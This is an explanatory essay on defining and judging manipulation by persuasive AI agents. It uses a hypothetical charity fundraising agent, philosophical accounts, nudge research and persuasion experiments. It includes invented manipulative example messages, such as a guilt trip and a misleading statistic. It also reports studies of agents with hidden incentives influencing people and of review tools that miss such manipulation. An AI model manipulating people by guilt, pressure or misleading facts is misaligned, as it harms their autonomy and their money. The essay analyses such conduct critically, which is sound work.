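Defenders disagree about how to decide what counts as a fault. Noggle's 1996 account and Mills's use the influencer's own standards. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's version with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and rationality. But using the influencer's standards seems to imply that persuaders who believe everything they say can't be manipulating anyone, however badly they mislead people. Hanna prefers an objective standard, based on whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. That standard is easier to use with AI. Nobody knows whether a model has standards of its own,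 but anyone with the charity's accounts can check whether a claim about its spending is misleading.

Nagging is a hard case for trickery accounts, because a person who gives in to the tenth request may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions and may simply want the nagging to stop. In 2025 Noggle replied that this kind of pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Nagging and lying would then both induce mistakes, and one account could cover them. But giving up a few pence to end an unpleasant conversation can be sensible. In an encyclopedia entry, Noggle leaves open whether the argument will convince people.

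### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation in their 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best choice but takes it to protect the relationship with the doctor, who has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient could refuse, so this isn't coercion, but refusing would be awkward and difficult. On this view, manipulation includes pressure that makes it harder to say no but is too weak to count as coercion.

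A test based on pressure easily covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, but it has trouble with a smooth lie that puts no pressure on anyone. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore say only that it is one way to manipulate someone. They also need to say how much pressure is too much, because even a polite request for a donation can be awkward to refuse. Joel Rudinow answered that pressure is manipulative only if the persuader aims it at a weakness they believe will leave the person unable to resist.

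Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice in the persuader's character, that of trying too hard to influence others, or doing so in the wrong ways or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as not trying to stop a drunk friend from driving home. Her account covers both tricks and pressure, but it may be too broad. A person who keeps offering sound arguments after someone has asked them to stop is trying too hard, yet they don't seem to be manipulating anyone. A charity agent that answers a clear refusal with a fifth accurate fact would also be trying too hard.

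A builder could combine the accounts, as Rudinow did in 1978, and count anything that involves trickery or pressure as manipulation. Klenk objects that a combined test produces all the false alarms of the tests it combines. He also points out that different failures need different remedies. A disclaimer, for example, may deal with hidden influence but does nothing about pressure. But an operator can handle this second problem by recording which part of the test a message failed.

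### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own test depends on why the persuader chose a particular method. Influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the choice of method isn't explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the person. For example, a scammer who messages a parent while posing as their child in distress may plan every word, but only to get the money, and would use another method if it worked better. Klenk calls this attitude indifference, and earlier called it carelessness.

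The test works best for automated systems. Website owners can use software that tries out several page designs and keeps whichever sells most. The winning page may trick customers even though nobody wanted to trick them. On Klenk's account, the owner may still be acting manipulatively, having cared only about sales. Reinforcement learning that scores a charity agent on donations works in much the same way, but it selects sentences instead of page designs. In 2024 Klenk treated training for effective influence as a possibility for future systems, but developers now train systems this way.

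Taken literally, though, the test can classify honest messages as manipulative. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment explained what donations achieve, a strategy that had already worked well. If that success was the only reason for choosing the strategy, even accurate explanations would count as manipulation. Klenk accepts the related risk that all generative AI might be manipulative by definition.

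To help with this, he suggests that a reviewer work out what the agent would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this particular person, then compare that with what it did say. A large gap suggests indifference to revealing those reasons. An agent that accurately explains the effects of a donation would mostly pass, whatever the operator's motives.

### Philosophers who doubt that a definition will help

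Cohen (2025) calls manipulation pervasive but not well understood in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject. He argues in the book that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that its examples resemble one another but don't all share a single feature. On this account, an influence looks more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. The resemblance is stronger when the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects the person doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation.

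Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts putting a nervous guest at ease by non-rational means as manipulation, and social life would be much harder without it. His view conflicts with the ordinary use of "manipulation" as a criticism. It also makes acceptable manipulation a matter of degree and gives a builder no way to tell how much is too much.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. In her view, when it is wrong, it infringes some other right; a misleading claim, for example, might infringe a right not to be deceived. This account works well for lies, but it is much less clear what right a guilt trip infringes. Inventing a right against guilt trips would only restate the claim that they are wrong.

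Barnhill's later work has the most practical advice. She argues that, for many purposes, people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative, and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. A developer would learn far more from a reviewer's note that the charity agent "blames the persuadee for something that isn't wrong" than from the word "manipulative". The reviewer still has to judge whether the feature is bad, but can use the other accounts to decide what to look for.

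### Can a model without intentions manipulate?

Gorin, Hanna and Renzo all describe manipulation as deliberate or intentional. The influencer-centred version of the trickery account also requires that the persuader be trying to induce something faulty. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything in this sense.

Even among humans, manipulation may not need much intention. Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. It seems plausible that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intention has to say that Joan isn't manipulating them.

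The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four answers for machines:

- **Manipulation needs no intention.** A system can manipulate people whatever is or isn't going on inside it.
- **Manipulation needs intention, so these systems don't manipulate.** What they do may still be harmful, but it needs another name.
- **Machines manipulate only in a looser sense.** Jessica Pepp and colleagues take this view, and Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influence.
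- **Manipulation needs only a lack of concern for how the influence works.** On Klenk's view, a system can lack this concern in the way it functions. A related view places the fault with designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

According to the encyclopedia, many people will probably dislike both of the simplest positions, that intention never matters and that machines can't manipulate. If intention never matters, it is hard to distinguish manipulation from accidental influence. If machines can't manipulate, an operator could have a model send messages that would be manipulative if an employee sent them. Calling the messages "manipulation-like" avoids a dispute about machine minds but doesn't settle whether a builder should allow them.

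Some research avoids the problem by defining influence without mentioning intention. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process in which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. One of its examples is LaMDA, a Google language model that convinced the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was sentient, although Google did not intend this. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the person being influenced and holds that their behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions.

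The charity agent is easier to judge than LaMDA because its operator intends to get donations, though nobody may have intended the guilt trip the agent uses to get them. For a builder, the most useful view is that designers can be at fault for taking too little care. This view doesn't require a theory of machine minds, and it assigns responsibility to people who can change the system.

### Two frameworks written for AI

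*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll and colleagues, replaces the single question with four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so helps it score well on its objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the framework, gives the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see on websites and may have an incentive to make their users' behaviour more predictable. A charity agent trained to maximise donations would have an incentive to use guilt if guilt raised more money.

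In this framework, a system intends a behaviour if people can make sense of the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require a human-like mind, and it separates a systematic pattern from a chance effect. If the agent used guilt on people who had hesitated but not on those who had already agreed, that would be evidence of intent.

Covertness is how unaware people are of the ways the system influences them, and harm is whether they end up worse off. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. An open guilt trip is one such case. An honest appeal and a guilt trip may both raise money, fit a plan and be obvious to the person being persuaded. Only harm then distinguishes them, so a builder using this framework has to count feeling pressured or ashamed as a harm.

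El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output as model output likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. The definition doesn't mention intent, so a reviewer can apply it without deciding whether the model has any.

They also separate process harm from outcome harm. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI could use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, who might then develop an eating disorder. Arguments count as rational persuasion only if the person can understand them, so overwhelming someone with technical language would be manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

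El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to track calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. They also say there is wide agreement that the process harms of manipulation are bad. That is generally true, but philosophers disagree about which messages cause such harm. Their definition is also broad, because relying on a mental shortcut is often sensible, as when people believe a credible witness without thinking the matter through.

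Researchers also disagree about what process harm is. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as harm to autonomy or to the integrity of someone's thinking. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence to claim that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

But someone who doubts the harm to autonomy can still object to the process. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) points out that manipulation replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who often know less about their lives. The charity agent, for example, doesn't know who needs the money for the bus.

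### Three messages from the charity agent

Suppose that the agent has said it is an AI raising money for the charity, and that the persuadee has made no earlier promise to give. Consider three invented messages:

- **A true, vivid story.** "Amina is seven and used to miss school to fetch water. Since the charity paid for a well in her village, she hasn't missed a week." Amina is real, and her story is typical of what donations achieve.
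- **An open guilt trip.** "You earned this money in ten minutes. Could you really live with yourself if you kept all of it while children go hungry?"
- **A true but misleading statistic.** "In our school-meals project, 97 cents of every dollar went directly to children." The figure for the whole charity is 80 cents, and this donation will go into its general fund.

The table shows whether each message counts as manipulation under each test, and what a reviewer would need to know beyond the transcript. Barnhill's advice and the framework of Carroll and colleagues don't give a yes-or-no answer, so their rows describe what a reviewer would record.

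| Test | True story | Open guilt trip | Misleading statistic | What the transcript lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason altogether | No | No | No | Whether the persuadee thought about it |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, if the emotional appeal is obvious | No | Yes | What the persuadee could easily have noticed |
| Failing to track reasons (Gorin, Hanna, Renzo) | No | Yes, if shame drives the gift | Yes, if deliberate | What moved the persuadee; the agent's aim |
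| Trickery or mistakes (Noggle, Mills, Barnhill) | No, if the feeling fits the facts | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | The facts; on some versions, the agent's aim |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | Yes | No | How hard it felt to refuse |
| Excessive influence (Baron) | Probably not | Yes | Yes | The agent's aim and usual conduct |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Only if the agent was indifferent to informing people | Very probably | Very probably | Why the agent chose the message |
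| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Weak resemblance | Strong resemblance | Fairly strong resemblance | The agent's aim; the effect on the persuadee |
| Breach of another right (Gibert) | No | Unclear | Yes, if people have a right not to be misled | Which rights people have |
| Objectionable feature (Barnhill's advice) | Strong emotion that fits the facts | Undeserved blame | Leaves out the figure that matters | The facts |
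| Incentives, intent, covertness, harm (*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*) | Open, little harm | Open, some distress | Covert, money given on a false belief | The training objective; any sign of planning; the effect on the persuadee |
| Likely damage to decision-making (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | The facts; how people usually react |

The misleading statistic counts as manipulation under nearly all of the tests, even though a fact-checker would mark it true. The story is acceptable under most of them, but only if Amina is typical. If hers were the only village where the project had worked, the story would be true but misleading, like the statistic.

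An operator that screened only for hidden influence would allow the guilt trip, while one that screened only for pressure would block it but allow the misleading statistic. So the choice of test matters most for messages that are unpleasant but open, which a charity agent can easily write.

### What a transcript can and can't settle

A reviewer with only the transcript can make a reasonable guess about pressure, because insults, repeated requests and undeserved blame are visible in the words. Many of the features that El-Sayed and colleagues worry about, such as threats and attempts to stir up fear, are also visible. But the words can mislead, as in Klenk's example, "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. To tell which, the reviewer has to know whether there was a promise and why the speaker brought it up.

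A reviewer needs the transcript and the charity's accounts to catch the misleading statistic. This is the easiest gap to fill, because an operator can give reviewers the same facts it gives the agent. Access to those facts makes an objective version of the trickery test fairly practical. The reviewer asks what the message would lead an ordinary person to believe or feel, and whether the facts support it.

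Tests for hidden influence and for failure to track reasons also require facts about the person being persuaded. Asking people whether the agent misled them won't reveal much, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments barely noticed inaccurate claims. An operator could instead show the missing 80-cent figure to a random half of the people its agent talks to before they decide. If that half gave much less than the others, the omission probably increased donations.

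To apply Klenk's test, or any test that depends on intent, the reviewer needs facts about the agent: its system prompt, what its training rewarded and what it says in similar conversations. A covert goal may leave little trace in the text. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which agents given only a hidden incentive influenced people nearly as much as agents given explicit psychological strategies. In Shen and colleagues' own study, the manipulative strategies that automated tools found in transcripts didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

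Reviewing one message at a time can also miss cases where a person gives in to the sheer number of claims, even when each one is true. To detect this, a reviewer would have to look at the whole conversation, and probably at what the person remembered of it.

For the charity agent, a workable choice is to test messages for trickery and pressure, and to test the agent itself for carelessness. A message fails if it would be much less persuasive to someone who knew the relevant facts and felt free to say no. The agent fails if its instructions and training would lead it to keep using a message that raises money after reviewers found that it misled people. These tests won't settle every case, and reviewers will disagree about how awkward a message can make it to say no before it fails.

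The "no moral right" line from the 2019 dialogue, in which the persuader pledged to match a gift of the full $0.30, is a fair case for testing this choice. If the pledge was sincere, it contained no trick, and the promised second gift was a real reason to give. But "I'll match whatever you give" would have offered the same reason without making a smaller gift awkward. The actual wording added mild pressure, so a reviewer could reasonably ask the builder to have the agent use the plainer offer, provided the operator really pays the match.

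## Deciding whether the agent may persuade at all

An agent that never sends a manipulative message can still have a bad goal. An operator might use such an agent to talk people into giving away their rent money by telling them only accurate facts. The goal therefore needs its own approval, and that review should start by asking who wants the person to change and who gains if they do.

### Three kinds of goal

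Someone who signs up with a stop-smoking service has asked the agent to persuade them to quit. That request permits persuasion only for that purpose, so the agent may remind them why they wanted to quit but not sell them a gym membership. They can withdraw the request, but a smoker who types "leave me alone, I'm having one" at midnight may be withdrawing it or may be in the situation they wanted help with. The service can ask at sign-up how hard the agent should push at such moments, and agree with the person on a phrase that always makes it stop.

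In other cases the operator wants to influence people for their own good without being asked. An employer might want its staff to save for retirement, or a clinic might want its patients vaccinated. The operator then needs good grounds for thinking those people would agree that they are better off. The matter must also fall within the operator's role. Patients expect a clinic to bring up vaccines, but they might resent the same message from their bank. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, similarly argues that even an influence people can easily resist may be wrong if the influencer has no standing to interact with them in that way.

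The charity agent's goal is to raise money for other people. The persuadee's own benefit can't justify this goal, because the persuadee ends up with less money. A charity may ask for a donation, as anyone may, but a good cause gives it no authority over what people do with their pay. Permission to ask for a donation is much weaker than permission to get one.

Operators can easily misdescribe the kind of goal they have. One of Saghai's examples is a US health programme that gives patients generic drugs unless they ask for the brand name. The default mainly saves the programme money, so the patients' good can't be its whole justification. He also mentions vaccination programmes that don't benefit the person who gets the vaccine. An agent promoting such a programme is in the same position as the charity agent.

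### Thaler and Sunstein's case for nudging

Most of the careful argument about steering people towards good choices concerns nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the basic case for them in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). They argue that people often have no firm preferences, and that default rules, framing and starting points inevitably influence their choices. They conclude that some paternalism, meaning influence over people for their own good, is unavoidable, and that institutions should steer people towards what improves their lives while leaving every option open.

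Their later book *Nudge* adds the standard that this steering should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which is supposed to find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver pick the destination. He accepts that this is paternalism, and the standard is meant to limit what paternalists may do.

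The standard is easy to apply when people already know what they want. Sunstein describes a heart patient who forgets his medicine and is glad of his doctor's text messages. The standard also works for people who struggle with self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he could quit and finally does because of the graphic pictures on the packet. The economist Robert Sugden had guessed that few people would admit to self-control problems. Sunstein asked about 200 online workers, and 70% said they had some problem of this kind, though he calls this only a preliminary test.

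People's own judgement is a poor test of a nudge when the nudge creates their preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, an employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and keeps it. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked and kept that one too. Mary judges herself better off with whichever plan she gets, so the employer can't use her judgement to choose between them. Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or finding out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

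Many of the people the charity agent tries to persuade are probably in Mary's position, because they may not have thought about donating until the agent brought it up. Donors may later say they are happy with their gift, but people who kept the money might be just as happy. The operator could follow Sunstein's second suggestion and give a random group the key facts about the charity with a plain donation form. If the agent raised far more than the form, the operator would need to find out what the conversation added besides information.

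### Unavoidable influence and deliberate influence

This argument relies heavily on the claim that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. A surgeon describing an operation has to start with either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate. If the choice will influence people anyway, it seems odd to object when someone makes it with good intentions.

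People can't escape all non-rational influence, but that doesn't by itself make it acceptable to use it on them deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones uses the crush to bump that rival out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable plainly doesn't excuse this deliberate bump.

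The argument is even weaker for a conversational agent. A donation form has to list the amounts in some order, but nobody has to attach a chatbot to it. An operator that chooses to start a persuasive conversation can't defend the whole conversation by pointing out that every form has a layout.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch gave the best-known philosophical objection to nudging in a 2010 essay, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. They agree that nudges leave people's options almost untouched, but argue that nudges can reduce autonomy, which they define as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. They compare a seat-belt law with an imaginary subliminal message that makes television viewers brush their teeth. The law limits what drivers may do, but drivers who obey it know what they are doing and why. Hausman and Welch think the message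 could threaten liberty more than the law does, because it interferes with how people decide and is so easy to abuse.

Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that people keep their agency because they remain free to choose, and that they always exercise it in surroundings that influence them. This is true, but it mostly doesn't address Hausman and Welch's objection. They already accept that the options remain, and object to one person deliberately substituting their own judgement for someone else's.

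They accept some nudges. When shaping a choice is unavoidable, they think it must be permissible, though they still see something troubling in doing it deliberately. They also approve of measures that counteract bad decisions without favouring an option, such as cooling-off periods. A charity's agent could let donors change or cancel their gift until the next day. If the operator expects to lose a lot of money this way, its agent may be securing gifts that donors regret.

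### Whether people can easily say no

Saghai tries to defend nudges against this objection with a stricter definition. He argues that a nudge must leave people's options open and also be easy to resist. For that, people must be able to notice the pressure and hold back from going along with it, and nothing in the situation can make either much harder. He calls influences that fail this test "behavioural prods". One example, which viewers can resist but not easily, is a drug advertisement in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

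De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, dispute the requirement that people be able to notice a nudge. Someone who hates salad can walk past a shelf of it without realising that the manager put it there on purpose. That seems right for people with firm preferences, who need the least protection.

Saghai also lists conditions that make it harder to resist, including time pressure, stress, tiredness, distraction and deference to authority. An online worker at the end of a long session may well be tired, and may suspect that the person paying them wants them to donate, even if the agent never says so. An operator can reduce these pressures by telling the worker they will be paid whatever they decide, and by letting them answer later.

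But Saghai acknowledges a gap in his test. It depends on whether people could easily refuse if they wanted to, so it doesn't apply to people who have no view yet. He says that influences that create a preference from nothing don't count as nudges, although they aren't necessarily wrong. The people the charity agent typically tries to persuade fall outside Saghai's test, and Sunstein's gives no clear answer about them, so a builder can't defend the agent by calling it a nudge.

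### When the nudger can answer back

Unlike a cafeteria shelf, which looks the same to everyone and can't respond to a complaint, a conversational agent can ask people what they want. That removes much of the guesswork about what would make them better off "as judged by themselves". The agent can also give reasons, present a risk both ways and answer questions. In these ways it could respect people's judgement better than any default setting.

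The agent can also respond to every refusal. People can ignore a product on a shelf without effort, but turning down an agent that has a new reply to each excuse gets harder every time. Saghai judges policies by whether the average person could easily resist them, a standard that fits poorly when the agent adjusts its approach to each person. The agent can also create a preference in someone early in the conversation, then quote it back when asking for money.

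Defenders of nudges also argue that nudges are mild. That defence is hard to extend to conversations as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even if most of the effect later faded.

### How well nudges work

Researchers have had a long statistical dispute over how mild nudges are. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average nudged person did better than about 67% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect.

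Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates averages like this one. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages across several corrections for this bias. It also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study.

| Nudges | Published average | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results only |
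|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Changes to the information people see | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Prosocial behaviour | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The title of the reanalysis is easy to misread. Across all nudges, the data fitted a small average effect about as well as no effect. For prosocial nudges, the main analysis gave strong evidence against an average effect, but the version with the most precise results was inconclusive. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average is zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

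Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume effects are spread symmetrically around their average. About 91% of the published results are positive. This could mean that researchers left many negative results unpublished, as the corrections imply, or that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even in Maier and colleagues' own model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

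The first part of this objection is strong, but the 0.26 is less useful than it looks. Whenever effects vary around zero, the positive ones have a positive average, and an operator doesn't know in advance whether its own nudge will have a positive effect.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless, even when corrected. According to Replication Index, one of the largest effects in the dataset, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when the staff served bigger portions. A charity can learn very little about donations from that result, so the objection is reasonable.

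Trials by government nudge units are more informative because researchers had access to the units' full records, including the failures. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos. In 126 government trials covering 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The best guess seems to be that nudges have a small, real effect. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, also found a small effect when they pooled nudges with other methods across 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after.

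Two further findings bear on which goals to approve. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that people are more susceptible to a nudge when it points to an option they already wanted. If so, nudges work best when they help people do what they already meant to do, which is also when they are easiest to justify. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covered 89 studies of messages that try to improve people's health by telling them how others behave, and found no effect after correction. A clinic's agent therefore probably gains little by telling patients that most of their neighbours have had the vaccine.

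We can't use these figures to estimate what a persuasive agent can do, because a default setting is very different from a 14-minute conversation. An operator can't cite weak nudges to show that its agent is harmless, or successful ones to show that it will work.

### Boosting

Boosting, the main alternative to nudging, improves people's ability to choose rather than changing the situation in which they choose. A boosting agent could teach a smoker to recognise what sets off a craving, or show a patient how to tell a large increase in a tiny risk from a large risk. In the charity case, it might explain how to look up what any charity spends on its programmes.

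A boost is easier to reconcile with Hausman and Welch's concern for autonomy because it leaves people better able to judge for themselves, but the evidence that boosts work is thinner. Kaiser and colleagues' overall average combines boosts with nudges and incentives, so it doesn't show how well boosts work alone. *Emotion Beyond Bias* predicts that boosts which only teach thinking skills will have trouble changing behaviour that people must keep up despite temptation, such as not smoking, but nobody has tested this directly.

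An operator's response to boosting also shows what it wants. Someone who learns to compare charities may decide that another one deserves the money, and an operator that wants people to give well should be content with that. An operator that objects because it only wants to increase its own donations may still ask for money, but it shouldn't claim to be helping people choose.

### Whether a good end can justify manipulation

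If manipulation would achieve a good goal more often, whether that justifies it depends on how wrong manipulation is. Philosophers have three main answers to that question.

If manipulation is absolutely wrong, no consequence can justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. An interrogator who manipulates her into revealing its location seems justified, which is why few philosophers hold the absolute view.

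If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, it always counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it. An interrogator may manipulate a terrorist, for example, but should use an honest method if one would work as well. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong, circumstances can cancel the presumption against it, so a footballer who fakes a pass has nothing to regret. Marcia Baron combines these two views. She holds that some manipulation isn't wrong at all, and that other considerations may outweigh the wrongness of the rest.

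The charity agent's manipulation isn't justified on Baron's combined view. The people it talks to haven't agreed to a game in which trickery is part of the fun, so the presumption against manipulation stands. To outweigh it, the operator would need to be preventing something terrible and have no honest way to do so. But the agent can honestly explain what donations achieve, which worked well in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment. Adding up the small gifts from 100,000 conversations doesn't help either, because the operator would also have to add up 100,000 acts of manipulation.

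Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation can be wrong even when it helps the person manipulated, so harm can't be the only thing that makes it wrong. Someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal, he writes, still isn't treating you as "free to choose whether to pursue your own ends and how." The manipulator has imposed an end of their own, which is that you succeed.

Sarah Buss thinks philosophers exaggerate the threat manipulation poses to autonomy. She argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice to its target, and that people who value their autonomy wouldn't reject all of it. Courtship, for example, is full of manipulation that many people would be sorry to lose. Cohen similarly holds that manipulation isn't typically bad.

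They are probably right about much of everyday life, but their examples don't apply well to an operator. Two people on a date can both use the same tactics, and each can learn what the other is like. The person an AI agent tries to persuade faces a system that may have practised on thousands of others, and will probably never deal with it again. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship explains the difference better. A charity and a stranger have hardly any relationship, so the stranger hasn't accepted anything beyond an honest request.

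Persuasion is easier to justify when the user has asked for it. Someone who tells a stop-smoking agent to nag them whenever they mention cigarettes has chosen the means as well as the end, which answers most of Renzo's objection. But a request for nagging doesn't permit the agent to invent a frightening test result.

### Staying neutral or giving advice

An agent could avoid all this by setting out the facts and never taking a side. Hausman and Welch ask almost as much of governments, which they think should be reluctant to influence citizens by anything other than rational persuasion. That standard still lets a government argue for a side, which a neutral agent would not do. One argument for neutrality is that the operator may be wrong about what is good for people, and an agent that talks to a million people would repeat the mistake to all of them. A neutral agent also can't present its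 operator's interests as advice.

Neutrality has drawbacks too. Baron's vice of doing too little includes withholding advice that could help. A patient who asks a clinic's agent whether to have a vaccine wants an answer. If the evidence clearly favours vaccination for that patient, a balanced list of pros and cons would be misleading. In *The Ethics of Nudging*, Sunstein goes further, arguing that concern for people's welfare often requires nudging, and that some nudges serve autonomy by saving people's limited attention for what matters most to them.

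The duty to advise is strongest when someone has asked for advice, the stakes for them are high and the adviser knows more than they do. The clinic's agent often meets all three conditions. The charity agent meets none, because the person it approaches didn't ask and isn't in danger, and only that person knows what else the money is for. If the charity agent stays silent, children may lose a donation, but nobody has failed the person it would have approached. So the charity may ask for a donation, but under Baron's argument it has no duty to press for one.

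### Questions for approving a goal

The fourth question below adapts Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, which forbids a government from choosing policies that it couldn't or wouldn't defend to its citizens. The vaccination agent answers patients in a clinic's app.

| Question | Charity agent | Vaccination agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person ask for this? | No. They came to do a paid task. | Partly. They asked about the vaccine, and may or may not want a recommendation. |
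| Who gains, and who bears the cost? | Children gain and the persuadee pays. | The patient usually gains, and so do others. The patient bears any side effects. |
| Would the person endorse the goal if they knew the facts? | Many would, but some need the money. | Most would if the vaccine suits them. Some have medical reasons to refuse. |
| Would the operator explain the goal and its methods to these people? | Yes, if the goal is to make an honest request. Probably not, if it is to get the largest possible gift. | Yes, if the goal is a good decision. It would be harder if the clinic earned a bonus for each dose. |
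| Can the person refuse easily? | Only if their pay is safe and one clear "no" ends the request. | Only if refusing doesn't affect their care. |
| Would information or a boost be enough? | Often. A few facts and a plain form may do. | Often. Some patients only need a risk explained or an appointment booked. |

Both agents can pass, but not with the goals an operator might write first. The goal "maximise donations" gives no weight to a person's reasons for keeping their money. The operator could instead tell the agent to "ask for a donation, answer questions truthfully and accept the person's decision", which respects those reasons and still lets the agent make a good case.

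The goal "Increase vaccine uptake" has a similar fault, because a dose given to someone with a dangerous allergy would count as a success. The clinic could instead tell its agent to recommend the vaccine to patients the medical guidance covers, help them book, and refer patients to a clinician if they may have a medical reason to refuse. If the vaccine mainly protects other people, the agent should say so and ask for the patient's help, as a charity would.

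## Which persuasive strategies the agent may use

Once an operator has approved a modest goal, such as asking for a donation and accepting the answer, the builder has to decide what the agent may say. The test for trickery and pressure rules out several tactics that fundraisers use every day, so the builder will want to know how well the agent can persuade without them.

### An experiment with eight strategies

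The best evidence on this comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports two preregistered studies with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Participants chatted with a leading AI model, for seven minutes on average, about a real petition, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. The petitions included one on nuclear disarmament, one on the treatment of pigs and one on child poverty sponsored by Save the Children. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

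In the first study, with 8,000 people, talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. It also raised the average gift to the sponsoring organisation by 8 pence, out of a bonus of £0.50 to £4. The second study, with 9,950 people, compared eight sets of instructions for the AI. On average, the AI raised signing by 19.7 points.

| Strategy | What the instructions told the AI to do | Rise in signing (points) |
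|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Planning | Help the person decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Escalating commitment | Move from shared values to intentions to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotion | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity label | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
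| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they'd feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Build a case from evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

Planning alone came within 2.5 points of the combined strategy, and with about 1,000 people in each group, a gap that small could be due to chance. So a builder who bans escalating commitments and identity labels but keeps planning probably loses little persuasive effect. This is an inference, because no group received the combined strategy with just one part removed. The ranking might also be different for donations, since signing a petition is free.

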